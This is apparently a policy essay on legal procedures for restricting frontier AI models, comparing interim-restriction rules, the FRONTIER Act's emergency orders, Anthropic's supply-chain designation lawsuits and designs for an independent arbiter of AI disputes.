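A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can substitute its own judgment for the Commission's and cancel, reduce or increase the amount. A developer that appeals therefore risks a larger fine, but it gets a fresh decision from judges who had no part in the investigation.

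The Court has less power over an order to withdraw a model than over a fine, though the order might cost the developer far more. It can annul an unlawful order, but on complex technical questions EU judges have usually asked only whether the Commission made an obvious mistake. If the AI Office concluded that a model's safeguards were too weak and the developer had a reasonable case that they were strong enough, the Commission would probably win.

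The Commission may also have earlier decisions to defend. It approved a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. If a developer followed the code and its model still turned out dangerous, the Commission would have to judge a problem that its own approval had helped cause.

The Court has not yet reviewed a fine under these powers because they are too new. The Commission can request documents without telling the public, so a lack of announced cases would not prove that it has been idle. A European developer in Anthropic's position could at least have found out in advance who would decide, how long it had to reply and where to appeal. In an emergency, though, it might still have lost its model before it had a hearing.

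### Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department

Lutnick's terms for Anthropic resemble a settlement in which a government withholds a sanction if a company meets certain conditions, and decides for itself whether the company has met them. US prosecutors have long made such deals. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a criminal charge but promise to drop it if the company keeps to the agreement's terms for a set period.

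Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department in January 2021. The department had charged it with conspiring to defraud the FAA about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. It also promised to improve its programme for preventing fraud and to report on its progress for three years. The department did not appoint an outside monitor, so it relied heavily on what Boeing told it.

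The agreement let the department's Fraud Section decide, in its "sole discretion", whether Boeing had broken the terms. Boeing's only protection, much like that in section 558(c), was written notice and then 30 days to explain what had happened and what it had done to fix it. Boeing could not ask a judge or arbitrator to decide whether there had been a breach.

On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight over Oregon. In May the US Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" an adequate programme against fraud throughout its operations. Boeing replied that it had honoured the terms. An independent adjudicator might have found the dispute hard to decide, because a missing bolt is not fraud and "adequate" is a vague standard. Boeing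 could dispute the department's finding but not appeal it, and in July it agreed to plead guilty to the original charge.

Boeing's position was weak partly because of the clause on breach and partly because it had already admitted the facts, which would have left it little defence at a trial. The Justice Department could declare a breach on its own, but it still needed a court to convict Boeing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would not need a court to reimpose export controls.

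Sole discretion also let the department be lenient. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024 because he objected to a diversity provision in the process for choosing a monitor and to how little say the court would have over the monitor's work. In May 2025 the department, by then under a new administration, agreed to drop the case rather than take Boeing to trial. In return, Boeing would spend about $1.1 billion on fines, compensation and safety, and would hire a consultant in place of the monitor.

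Relatives of the people who died opposed this. In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the charge, writing that he did not believe dismissal was in the public interest but had no authority to refuse it on that ground. The department could find a breach without anyone's agreement and had almost as much freedom to forgive one.

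## Restrictions while the dispute is undecided

A developer that loses the first ruling will usually contest it, so someone has to decide what happens to the model in the meantime. In practice, that interim decision often settles the dispute.

If the model stays available, a ruling against the developer may come too late to prevent harm. Nobody can recall published weights or undo the break-ins that users carried out with a hosted model's help. If the authority restricts the model, a developer that wins its case after three months might find that customers no longer want the model, because developers replace their models quickly. The US government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in early July 2026, and by 1 September OpenAI was announcing its plans for GPT-6 Astra.

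The restrictions in force during a dispute also affect what the two sides will settle for. A developer that loses sales every day may accept terms it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic agreed to its new commitments in June 2026 while export controls were keeping Fable offline. An authority that can't stop the harm while the dispute continues may likewise accept weaker safeguards than it wanted.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

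An official who doesn't yet know whether a breach is real can err by leaving a dangerous model available or by restricting a model that complied. Let p be the probability that the breach is real, H the expected harm per day if it is real and the model stays available, and C the loss per day from restricting a compliant model.

Leaving the model available has an expected cost of pH per day. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because 1 − p is the probability that the developer complied. Restriction is therefore the better choice when

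pH > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + H) > C, so the condition becomes

p > C/(C + H)

Suppose that restricting a compliant model costs $50 million a day, and that a breach would do $2 billion of expected harm a day. The official should restrict the model if she thinks the probability of a breach is above 50/2,050, or about 2.4%, so she may have to restrict it even if she thinks the developer is very probably innocent. If the expected harm is only $50 million a day, the threshold rises to 50/100, or 50%.

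US judges face the same problem when they decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the trial. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner proposed almost exactly this formula for the decision. A colleague dissented, objecting to the attempt to turn a flexible judgement into algebra.

The numbers are even harder to estimate for AI. An expected harm of $2 billion a day could mean a one-in-500 chance each day of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. If the chance is really one in 5,000, H is $200 million and the threshold rises from 2.4% to 20%. No existing test of a model can reliably distinguish between those two chances. The formula still shows that fairly weak evidence can justify a restriction only if the danger is severe enough.

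### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the harm stops once the authority restricts the model. If a ruling will take 45 days, and C and H are both $50 million a day, the threshold for a hosted model is 50%. But suppose the developer wants to publish the weights, and copies of a dangerous model would keep doing $50 million of harm a day for three years. Making a compliant developer wait 45 days would cost $2.25 billion, while letting a non-compliant one publish would cause about $55 billion of harm, so the threshold drops to about 4%.

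A restriction can also do irreversible harm. A small company that can't sell its only product for 45 days may go bankrupt, even if it later wins the case.

The formula also covers only the choice between a full restriction and none. Suppose the authority could block just the model's hacking features, which would prevent 90% of the harm for 20% of the cost. If C and H are again $50 million, blocking those features is better than doing nothing when p is above about 18%. Shutting down the whole model is better than blocking those features only when p is above about 89%. Most real disputes probably fall between those figures, so an authority that can only shut a model down or leave it alone will often lack the best option. But some restrictions meant to be partial become total in practice, as when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone because it couldn't check which users were foreign.

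Each party is also likely to estimate H and C in its own favour. A developer might claim that a restriction would cost $200 million a day and that the harm is at most $10 million, which puts the threshold at 95%. The authority might put the cost at $10 million and the harm at $2 billion, for a threshold of 0.5%. If the probability of a breach is 30%, the restriction is justified on the authority's figures but not on the developer's.

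Both sets of figures need predictable corrections. A developer's lost sales overstate the loss to society, because many customers will switch to a rival. An authority's estimate of harm should exclude any harm people could do with other models anyway. The authority also estimates p, and its officials have a reason to favour restriction, because they usually get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they delayed.

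Finally, the formula ignores the cost of restricting a model if the breach turns out to be real. It is reasonable to ignore the developer's lost profits, because the developer had no right to them. But a hospital that relies on the model loses it whether or not the developer complied. If users like this bear the whole $50 million, restriction is the better choice only when pH > C. With H at $2 billion, the threshold for p rises only from 2.4% to 2.5%. With H at $50 million, restriction could at best break even, and only if the breach were certain.

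### Who has to prove what

Courts use a burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is unclear, and a few fixed standards for how strong the evidence must be, rather than calculating a new threshold for each case. The usual standard in US civil cases is "more likely than not", which matches the formula only when C and H are equal. Suppose H was $2 billion, C was $50 million and the evidence showed a 40% chance of a breach. An authority that had to meet the usual standard would lose, even though the expected harm would be $800 million a day from leaving the model available and $30 million a day from restricting it.

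A legislature could lower the standard of proof or make the developer prove that it complied. The developer holds the logs and knows the model best, so it is often better placed to prove what happened. But it may be impossible to prove that a model can't do something dangerous, since testers can always miss an ability that users later find. If a condition requires that the model lack a dangerous ability, making the developer prove compliance could amount to a ban.

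A compromise is to require evidence from both sides. The authority would first show a reasonable basis for suspicion, such as a log from a customer who got the model to attack a network. The developer would then have to produce its own records, and the adjudicator could assume that any records it withheld would have hurt its case. If neither side had the evidence, the law would still need to determine who loses.

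The standard of proof can also rise as a restriction gets longer. Under US procurement rules, an agency can suspend a contractor for suspected misconduct on "adequate evidence", which means enough information to support a reasonable belief that the misconduct occurred. The suspension normally ends after a year unless legal proceedings have begun. To debar a contractor, generally for up to three years, the agency usually needs to show that misconduct is more likely than not. The same approach would make sense for AI, because after several months an authority has had time to look for stronger evidence.

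### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act uses the phrase "adequate evidence" for emergency orders against AI models. These orders are in section 8 of the July text and may change before any vote. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text of Lori Trahan's revised version had not yet been released.

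The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer had followed its safety framework. Without such a risk, the Secretary could not act even on a clear breach of the framework. The attorney general would have to sue, and the model would normally stay available in the meantime.

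The text before the U.S. House of Representatives sets out the following timetable for an emergency order:

- **Day 0.** The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. He needs only a preliminary determination of the danger, and no technical assessment. He must normally give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand. If he thinks the danger is too close for that, he must explain why in writing and offer the chance to fix it promptly afterwards.
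- **Day 10.** This is the developer's last day to apply for an expedited hearing.
- **Day 40.** If the developer applied on day 10, the Secretary must rule by now, because he has 30 days from receiving the application. He may designate an officer to conduct the hearing.
- **Day 45.** The provisional order lapses if it is still in force. It lapses earlier if the Secretary rules early: after a ruling on day 20, it would end on day 27.
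- **Day 134.** A final order issued on day 44 lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

If the Secretary takes too long to decide, he has to let the developer switch the model back on. When the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary can't issue a final order until he has ruled on the application, and he must issue it while the provisional order is still in force. He can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

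The bill also allows partial restrictions, which the simple formula leaves out. An order could cover only certain users, purposes or means of access, or apply only while the model lacks a specified safeguard. It would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that could remove the danger. A developer could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

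At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence supports the order", a phrase the bill doesn't define. If courts borrowed its meaning from procurement law, a reasonable belief would be enough. The belief would only have to be that there is a "foreseeable and material" risk, not that a catastrophe would probably happen. Because H is so large in such cases, a low standard is easy to defend for the first 45 days.

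The same standard of evidence is harder to defend for later orders. The bill sets no higher standard for a final order or its renewals, so a fourth renewal could be based on evidence no stronger than what justified the original order. The developer would also have no right to a new hearing at each renewal, because the bill provides a hearing only for provisional orders.

The Secretary would also judge his own order. An outside expert could conduct the hearing, but the bill would not bind the Secretary to her conclusions. The developer would get one considerable advantage, the right to see all the information the Secretary relied on. The hearing provision has no exception for classified material, so a Secretary who acted on an intelligence report might have to disclose it to the developer or find other evidence.

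### What a court could do

No court could suspend or review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The only exception is for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue that Congress can't delegate such a power to the Secretary. It is less clear whether it could argue that the Secretary had used a valid power to punish it for criticising the president, because that complaint is about one order, not the law. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions judicial review but not the wait for a final order.

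If the Secretary never issued a final order, the courts might have nothing to review. He could take a model offline for 45 days, let the provisional order lapse and avoid the courts. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted only 18 days, so the bill would not have guaranteed a ruling on a restriction that short. A developer might instead use the bill's right to sue over restrictions "not taken in accordance with this section" and argue, for example, that the Secretary never explained in writing why he had skipped the notice. But the ban on reviewing provisional orders has no exception for that argument, so a judge might well refuse to hear it.

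The developer could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within 10 days and move as quickly as possible. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. The developer would have to show that the order was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Under this standard, a judge normally asks whether the official considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation, not whether the judge would have reached the same conclusion. If the Secretary had reasonable evidence that a model could design a virus and the developer had slightly better evidence that it couldn't, the Secretary would probably win.

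Either side could appeal within 30 days of the district court's judgment. A developer that ignored a final order while it was in force could not argue in an enforcement case that the order was invalid.

There is a reasonable case for briefly delaying court review of a provisional order, or for setting a high bar for suspending one. A judge who has had the papers for two days may be unable to tell a serious danger from an exaggerated one, and if she wrongly suspends the order, the developer might publish the weights that afternoon. That risk doesn't justify exempting an order from review once it has lapsed. Congress could let a court rule on the order afterwards, when the ruling would release no model early but the next Secretary would learn from it what the law allowed.

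In return for this power, the bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal agency or official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed for that reason under another law would be unenforceable unless that law expressly referred to section 8.

The clause's protection depends on the reason for a restriction. If the Secretary used export controls because a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the developer could go to court. If he said that foreign spies might gain a modest advantage from the model, the clause might not apply. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the Secretary's real reason. The clause could also conflict with the Department of Homeland Security's shutdown power under the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress wants both provisions, it will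 have to specify how they work together.

### Makena

The US drug Makena shows what can happen when a product stays on sale during a dispute. It was an injection to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one premature baby. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence if it then completes a trial to confirm that patients benefit. In the early trial, which had 463 women, those who took the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. This was a proxy for the outcome that mattered, the babies' health.

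- **February 2011.** The FDA approved Makena.
- **March 2019.** The company announced that the confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, had failed. It found no significant reduction in early births or in serious complications for the babies.
- **October 2019.** The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 to recommend withdrawal.
- **October 2020.** The FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw the approval. The company asked for a hearing, as the law allowed.
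- **October 2022.** The FDA held the hearing, and its advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market.
- **April 2023.** The FDA withdrew the approval with immediate effect.

Makena therefore stayed on sale for about four years after the company announced that the trial had failed. The parties agreed on the result but not on what it meant. The company argued that most of the women in the trial lived outside the United States, many of them in Russia and Ukraine, and were at lower risk than the Americans who needed the drug. It could keep selling Makena during the dispute without convincing anyone of this.

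At first there was some reason to wait. No other drug was approved for this purpose, so if Makena did help women at high risk, withdrawing it would have left them without a treatment. The 9–7 vote suggests that well-informed people could disagree. But it is hard to believe the question needed another three and a half years, especially when the company had so little reason to hurry.

The US health secretary can act faster, suspending a drug at once if it is an "imminent hazard" to the public. This happened in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. But Makena's main problem was that it probably didn't work. The FRONTIER Act would leave a similar gap. The Secretary could act in a day against catastrophic dangers, but a model would stay available during a lawsuit over an ordinary breach.

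Congress changed the law on accelerated approval in December 2022, after the Makena hearing but before the drug was withdrawn. The FDA can now require a company to have the confirmatory trial under way before approval. It also no longer has to offer the kind of hearing that Makena's maker received before it withdraws a drug. The company instead gets an explanation, a meeting with the FDA commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal. The FDA must also invite public comments, and consult its advisers if the company asks and they haven't already considered the issue. Congress shortened the dispute, but the drug still stays on sale until it is decided.

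### Whom each default favours

Two other proposals for AI would set the interim position differently. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only a federal judge could halt a model. The dangers that could justify this, as Baker Botts lists them, are much the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the model would stay available until the judge acted. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours if the evidence is strong, so the difference matters most when it is weak, secret or hard to understand. (Anthropic wrote the draft after the government had taken two of its own models offline without asking a judge.)

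The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

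| Procedure | Before a decision | If the decision is late |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Model restricted | Order lapses by day 45 |
| FRONTIER Act, breach without imminent catastrophic risk | Model normally available | Model stays available |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Model available until a judge halts it | Model stays available |
| American AI Security Act | Model not released | Developer may release it |
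| Accelerated approval of a drug | Drug on sale | Drug stays on sale |

Keeping the model available during the dispute favours the developer and its customers. Even a developer with a weak case benefits, because it can earn money for as long as it can prolong the dispute. The people who bear the risk, such as the owners of computers that the model might attack, usually have no part in the proceedings and may not know about the dispute.

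Restricting the model protects those people, but it also gives the authority a bargaining advantage, even if the authority is wrong about the breach. The developer may agree to conditions that the authority could never have justified at a hearing, just to get back on the market. Competitors also gain because they can sign up customers who have lost access. The same restriction does more damage to a small developer than to a large one, which can usually offer its customers an older model while it waits.

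Whichever side benefits from the interim position has a reason to prolong the dispute. A deadline helps only if missing it hurts the side that caused the delay. Makena's maker lost nothing when the FDA took two years to hold a hearing, whereas the Secretary of Commerce would lose his provisional order after 45 days. But a deadline that runs only against the government can reward a developer for obstructing the review. If a company took three weeks to give the NSA a working copy of its model, the agency might run out of time because of the company's delay. The clock should therefore start only when the reviewer has the access it needs, and stop if the developer takes that access away.

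## Courts, tribunals and the design of an independent arbiter

A deadline for resolving a dispute helps only if someone, preferably independent of both sides, is ready to decide it. Most legal systems leave this to general courts, whose judges may hear a patent claim one week and a bankruptcy the next.

A judge has no earlier decision about the model to defend. US federal judges hold office for life, so a president who dislikes a ruling can't dismiss them. They usually publish their reasons, so other developers can learn what a condition means before they break it. Their rulings also end the dispute, even if the loser can still argue that the judge got it wrong. H. L. A. Hart made the same point about the scorer in a game, whose rulings are final but can be mistaken.

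Courts are less good at the rest of the job. A federal lawsuit can easily outlast the commercial life of the model it concerns. A judge reviewing an agency's decision normally looks only at the evidence the agency had, so she can't run a proper test if the agency never did. Some of the evidence may be too secret for the developer to see. Judges also tend to accept any reasonable answer from the agency on technical questions, so the developer gets an independent opinion on how the agency behaved but often not on the model.

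### Fines and the right to a jury

The US Constitution limits which disputes an agency can decide by itself. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in civil cases of the kind that common-law courts used to hear. The Securities and Exchange Commission used an in-house procedure to fine a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, and his firm $300,000 for securities fraud, but in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that they had a right to a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the remedy mattered most, because a civil penalty punishes the defendant and traditionally only common-law courts could do that. The charge's close resemblance to ordinary fraud also mattered.

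Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the decision could threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties. But the Court left an exception for "public rights", which it has never fully defined. In 1977 the Court allowed fines for unsafe workplaces without a jury because the safety rules had no common-law equivalent. An AI authority would therefore probably need a jury trial to fine a developer for lying about a test. A fine for serving 5,000 users under a 1,000-user licence looks more like the workplace case, but this will remain uncertain until a court rules on it.

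The next big case concerned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which in 2024 fined four mobile phone companies for failing to protect customers' location data. The fines were about $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, $47 million for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint. The companies paid, then argued in three appeal courts that *Jarkesy* made the fines unconstitutional. Only AT&T won.

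On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure by 8 votes to 1. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FCC's fines are not binding. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury then decides the whole case afresh, giving no weight to the FCC's findings. No interest builds up in the meantime. The Court did not decide whether the companies should get a refund on the ground that the FCC's orders had misled them into paying, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he would have given the money back.

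Congress could copy this procedure for AI. The authority would investigate, hear the developer and announce a fine, which the developer could pay or wait for a trial. But a developer that waited might never face trial, because the Justice Department might have more urgent cases. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could avoid this problem by letting an agency bring its own lawsuits. It also finds some support in the decision for letting the accused choose between the agency's procedure and a jury.

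Both cases were about money. Suspending a licence is more like an injunction, which courts have traditionally granted without a jury, so *Jarkesy* probably doesn't apply to it. An authority may therefore be able to take a product worth billions off the market more easily than it can collect a $300,000 penalty.

### Who interprets the statute

The day after *Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. It did so in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

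Suppose a statute lets an authority suspend a licence if a model "fails a safety test", and the test software crashes halfway through. A judge would decide independently whether that counts as failing, because it is a question about what the statute means. But if the test finished and the parties disagreed about whether the model refused 94 requests or 96, the judge would normally accept the authority's count as long as the evidence reasonably supported it.

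Congress can also give the authority some power to interpret the statute. If the statute says that the authority "shall define" a safety test, the judge checks only that the definition is reasonable and within the power Congress granted. *Loper Bright* was about statutes, but the words most likely to cause disputes, such as "reliably refuse", would usually appear in a licence or a regulation. Judges may still give weight to the authority's reading of those documents if the text is truly ambiguous.

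### Two courts on Anthropic's designation

The Defense Department's exclusion of Anthropic is the best recent evidence on whether courts will examine an official finding against an AI developer. The department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts on security grounds. He relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C. It claimed that neither statute covered its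 conduct, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, that it had no fair chance to respond, and that he was punishing it for its public statements.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She looked closely at the department's finding, which rested entirely on a four-page memo written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the memo came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. The day after the department finalised the designation, Michael told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

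The government's reasons also changed. In March Michael told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. A week later he dropped this claim, and the government now accepts that Anthropic can't access the model once the department has installed it. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. She set the designation aside but left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere.

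The federal appeal court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning, which differs from Lin's on every main point:

| Question | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What is a supply-chain risk? | The risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, which doesn't cover open bargaining over contract terms | The risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, which covers training Claude to refuse some tasks |
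| Were milder measures available? | Hegseth never properly considered any | He could reasonably prefer a "clean break" |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes, because the government showed no urgency | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Was this punishment for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was the contract dispute |

The first disagreement arises from the statutes, because the one at issue in Washington has a broader definition. Judge Karen Henderson dissented there, arguing that the majority had still read it too broadly and that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do.

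The wording of the statutes doesn't explain the last disagreement. Lin's case covered some things that the other didn't, such as the ban on doing any business with contractors, which the government admitted had no basis in law. But both courts considered the same dispute and reached opposite conclusions about the motive. Independent judges can examine an official's motives, but they may not agree about them.

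The technical evidence was thin in both cases. The official record in California contained nothing on how Claude worked. Lin drew some background from an Anthropic executive's statement but wrote that her conclusion did not depend on it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority in Washington found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Neither court appears to have had an independent expert test how likely that was.

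The interim rulings differed just as much. Lin blocked the designation before her within weeks. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other one, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges' reluctance to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The judges expedited the case, but the final ruling came 200 days after Anthropic filed, compared with 171 days in California.

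Anthropic is therefore free of one designation and subject to the other. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises military contractors to treat the exclusion as still in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the department had found its reasons only after making its decision. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The full court does not seem to have answered by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably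 agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a serious argument that Lin went too far by giving too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty would justify buying from someone else, which Lin allowed, but it is harder to see why it would justify telling every contractor to drop Anthropic too.

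### Pilots' certificates

Some regulators have a specialised body above them that works much faster than a court. The FAA, which regulates US aviation, can suspend or revoke the certificate of a pilot or an airline, but the appeal goes to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency best known for investigating crashes. It works like this:

1. The FAA tells the pilot what she did wrong and normally lets her answer.
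2. If the FAA still wants to suspend her, it issues an order. She has 20 days to appeal, and she can usually keep flying until the Board decides.
3. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once. She then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether there really is an emergency, and the Board must answer within five days.
4. A judge employed by the Board hears the evidence. The FAA has to prove its case, and the Board doesn't have to accept the FAA's findings of fact.
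5. Either side can appeal to the Board's members. In an emergency case the Board must finish within 60 days of the pilot's appeal.
6. The pilot can then go to a federal court, and in some cases the FAA can too.

The third step is the most useful for AI because it separates the urgent question of whether the restriction must apply today from the slower question of whether the accused did anything wrong. Someone outside the FAA answers the urgent question within a week, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would rule on objections to his own emergency order.

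Until 2012 the Board generally had to accept how the FAA interpreted FAA rules unless the interpretation was arbitrary. Congress removed the requirement after pilots complained that it made appeals one-sided. The question of whether an arbiter must defer to the regulator's interpretation has a longer history in workplace safety.

### Workplace safety and *Martin v. OSHRC*

The US Department of Labor writes workplace safety rules, inspects factories and issues citations. An employer has 15 working days to contest a citation. The case then goes to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which has three members and no role in writing or enforcing the rules. One of its judges holds a hearing, the members may review the judge's decision, and the losing side can appeal to a federal appeals court. If the employer contests the citation in good faith, it doesn't have to fix the problem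 until the Commission's order is final.

*Martin v. OSHRC* (1991) arose after the US Labor Department cited a Colorado steel company because workers exposed to cancer-causing fumes had loose-fitting respirators. The department and the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission read the relevant regulation differently. The Supreme Court unanimously held that courts should follow the department's reading if it was reasonable, because the department wrote the rules and saw how they worked in practice, while Congress had given the Commission only a court-like role.

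If an AI law copied this arrangement, the authority could announce during a dispute that "reliably refuse" means at least 95 requests out of 100, and the arbiter might have to accept it. The arbiter would be independent on the facts but not on the words, which may be the only thing in dispute. (The Supreme Court has since narrowed the deference that agencies get on their own regulations, so *Martin* may now count for less.)

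The Commission also shows how easily a separate tribunal can stop working when nobody fills its vacancies. It needs two members to decide a case, and it had only one in April 2023 and none two years later. Its judges kept holding hearings, but employers and the department could not get a ruling on appeal.

### Construction dispute boards

Builders often can't wait for a court because a half-finished tunnel costs money every day. Many large contracts therefore set up a dispute board when work begins. Under the 2017 standard contract from FIDIC, an international federation of consulting engineers, the board usually has three members. The client and the contractor each nominate one, and the two sides agree on the third and split the board's fees equally.

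The board visits the site regularly and reads the progress reports, so it already knows the project when a dispute starts. Either side can refer a dispute to the board, which has 84 days to decide. Both sides must obey the decision immediately, even if they think it is wrong. A side that objects within 28 days can take the dispute to arbitration, and the arbitrators may reconsider everything. If neither side objects in time, the decision is final.

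The process for construction disputes is close to what an AI dispute needs, but construction disputes are mostly about money, so an arbitrator can usually correct a bad ruling by ordering one side to pay the other back. Once a model's weights are published, no payment can undo the release. An arbiter's decisions in AI disputes should therefore be binding immediately when they restrict a model, but permission to do something irreversible should take effect only after the time for an appeal has passed.

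### An arbiter for AI disputes

A workable arbiter could combine the Safety Board's deadlines, the Review Commission's separation from the enforcer and the dispute board's familiarity with the project. For a federal AI licence in the United States, it might look like this:

- Appointment and removal. The president nominates nine members, three lawyers and six technical experts, and the Senate confirms them for staggered six-year terms. One lawyer and two experts, drawn by lot, hear each case. The president can dismiss members only for neglect or misconduct, and members stay on until someone replaces them.
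- Funding. All licensed developers pay a levy based on their AI revenue, which Congress sets for five years at a time. Neither the authority nor an annoyed developer can then cut the budget after a bad ruling.
- Technical members. They vote on the facts and can rerun a test, but they must show both sides what they found and let them respond.
- Access. The developer supplies the exact version of the model in dispute, with its logs, at a secure site. If it withholds something, the arbiter may hold that against it.
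- Classified evidence. Members hold security clearances, and so does at least one lawyer for the developer. The developer itself gets a summary that is full enough to answer.
- Deadlines. The arbiter rules within five days on whether a restriction applies for now, and within 45 days on the breach. The 45 days start when it has the access it needs.
- Who may bring a case. The developer can challenge a restriction or a finding of breach. If the authority ignores a complaint for 30 days, a state attorney general can ask the arbiter to rule. Competitors can submit evidence but can't start a case, because they would have too much to gain from starting many.
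- Published reasons. The arbiter publishes its findings of fact, its reading of the condition and any dissent, leaving out only what would help an attacker.
- Appeal. Either side has 30 days to go to a federal appeal court, which decides questions of law for itself but accepts the arbiter's reasonable findings of fact.

The protection against dismissal may be the weakest part. The Supreme Court has become less willing to let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss officials, and in 2025 it let President Trump remove members of two labour boards while their lawsuits continued. Congress could instead use sitting federal judges, as it does for the court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents. A president can't dismiss judges, but the experts would then probably have to advise them rather than vote.

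The law should also specify what a developer could lose. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when it begins, since this affects how much of a hearing the Constitution requires. They also expect courts to treat limits on release as a possible restraint on speech, but one that can be justified if the licensing scheme has proper safeguards. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that those safeguards include a prompt decision by a judge. This is another reason to keep the arbiter's deadlines short and to allow an appeal.

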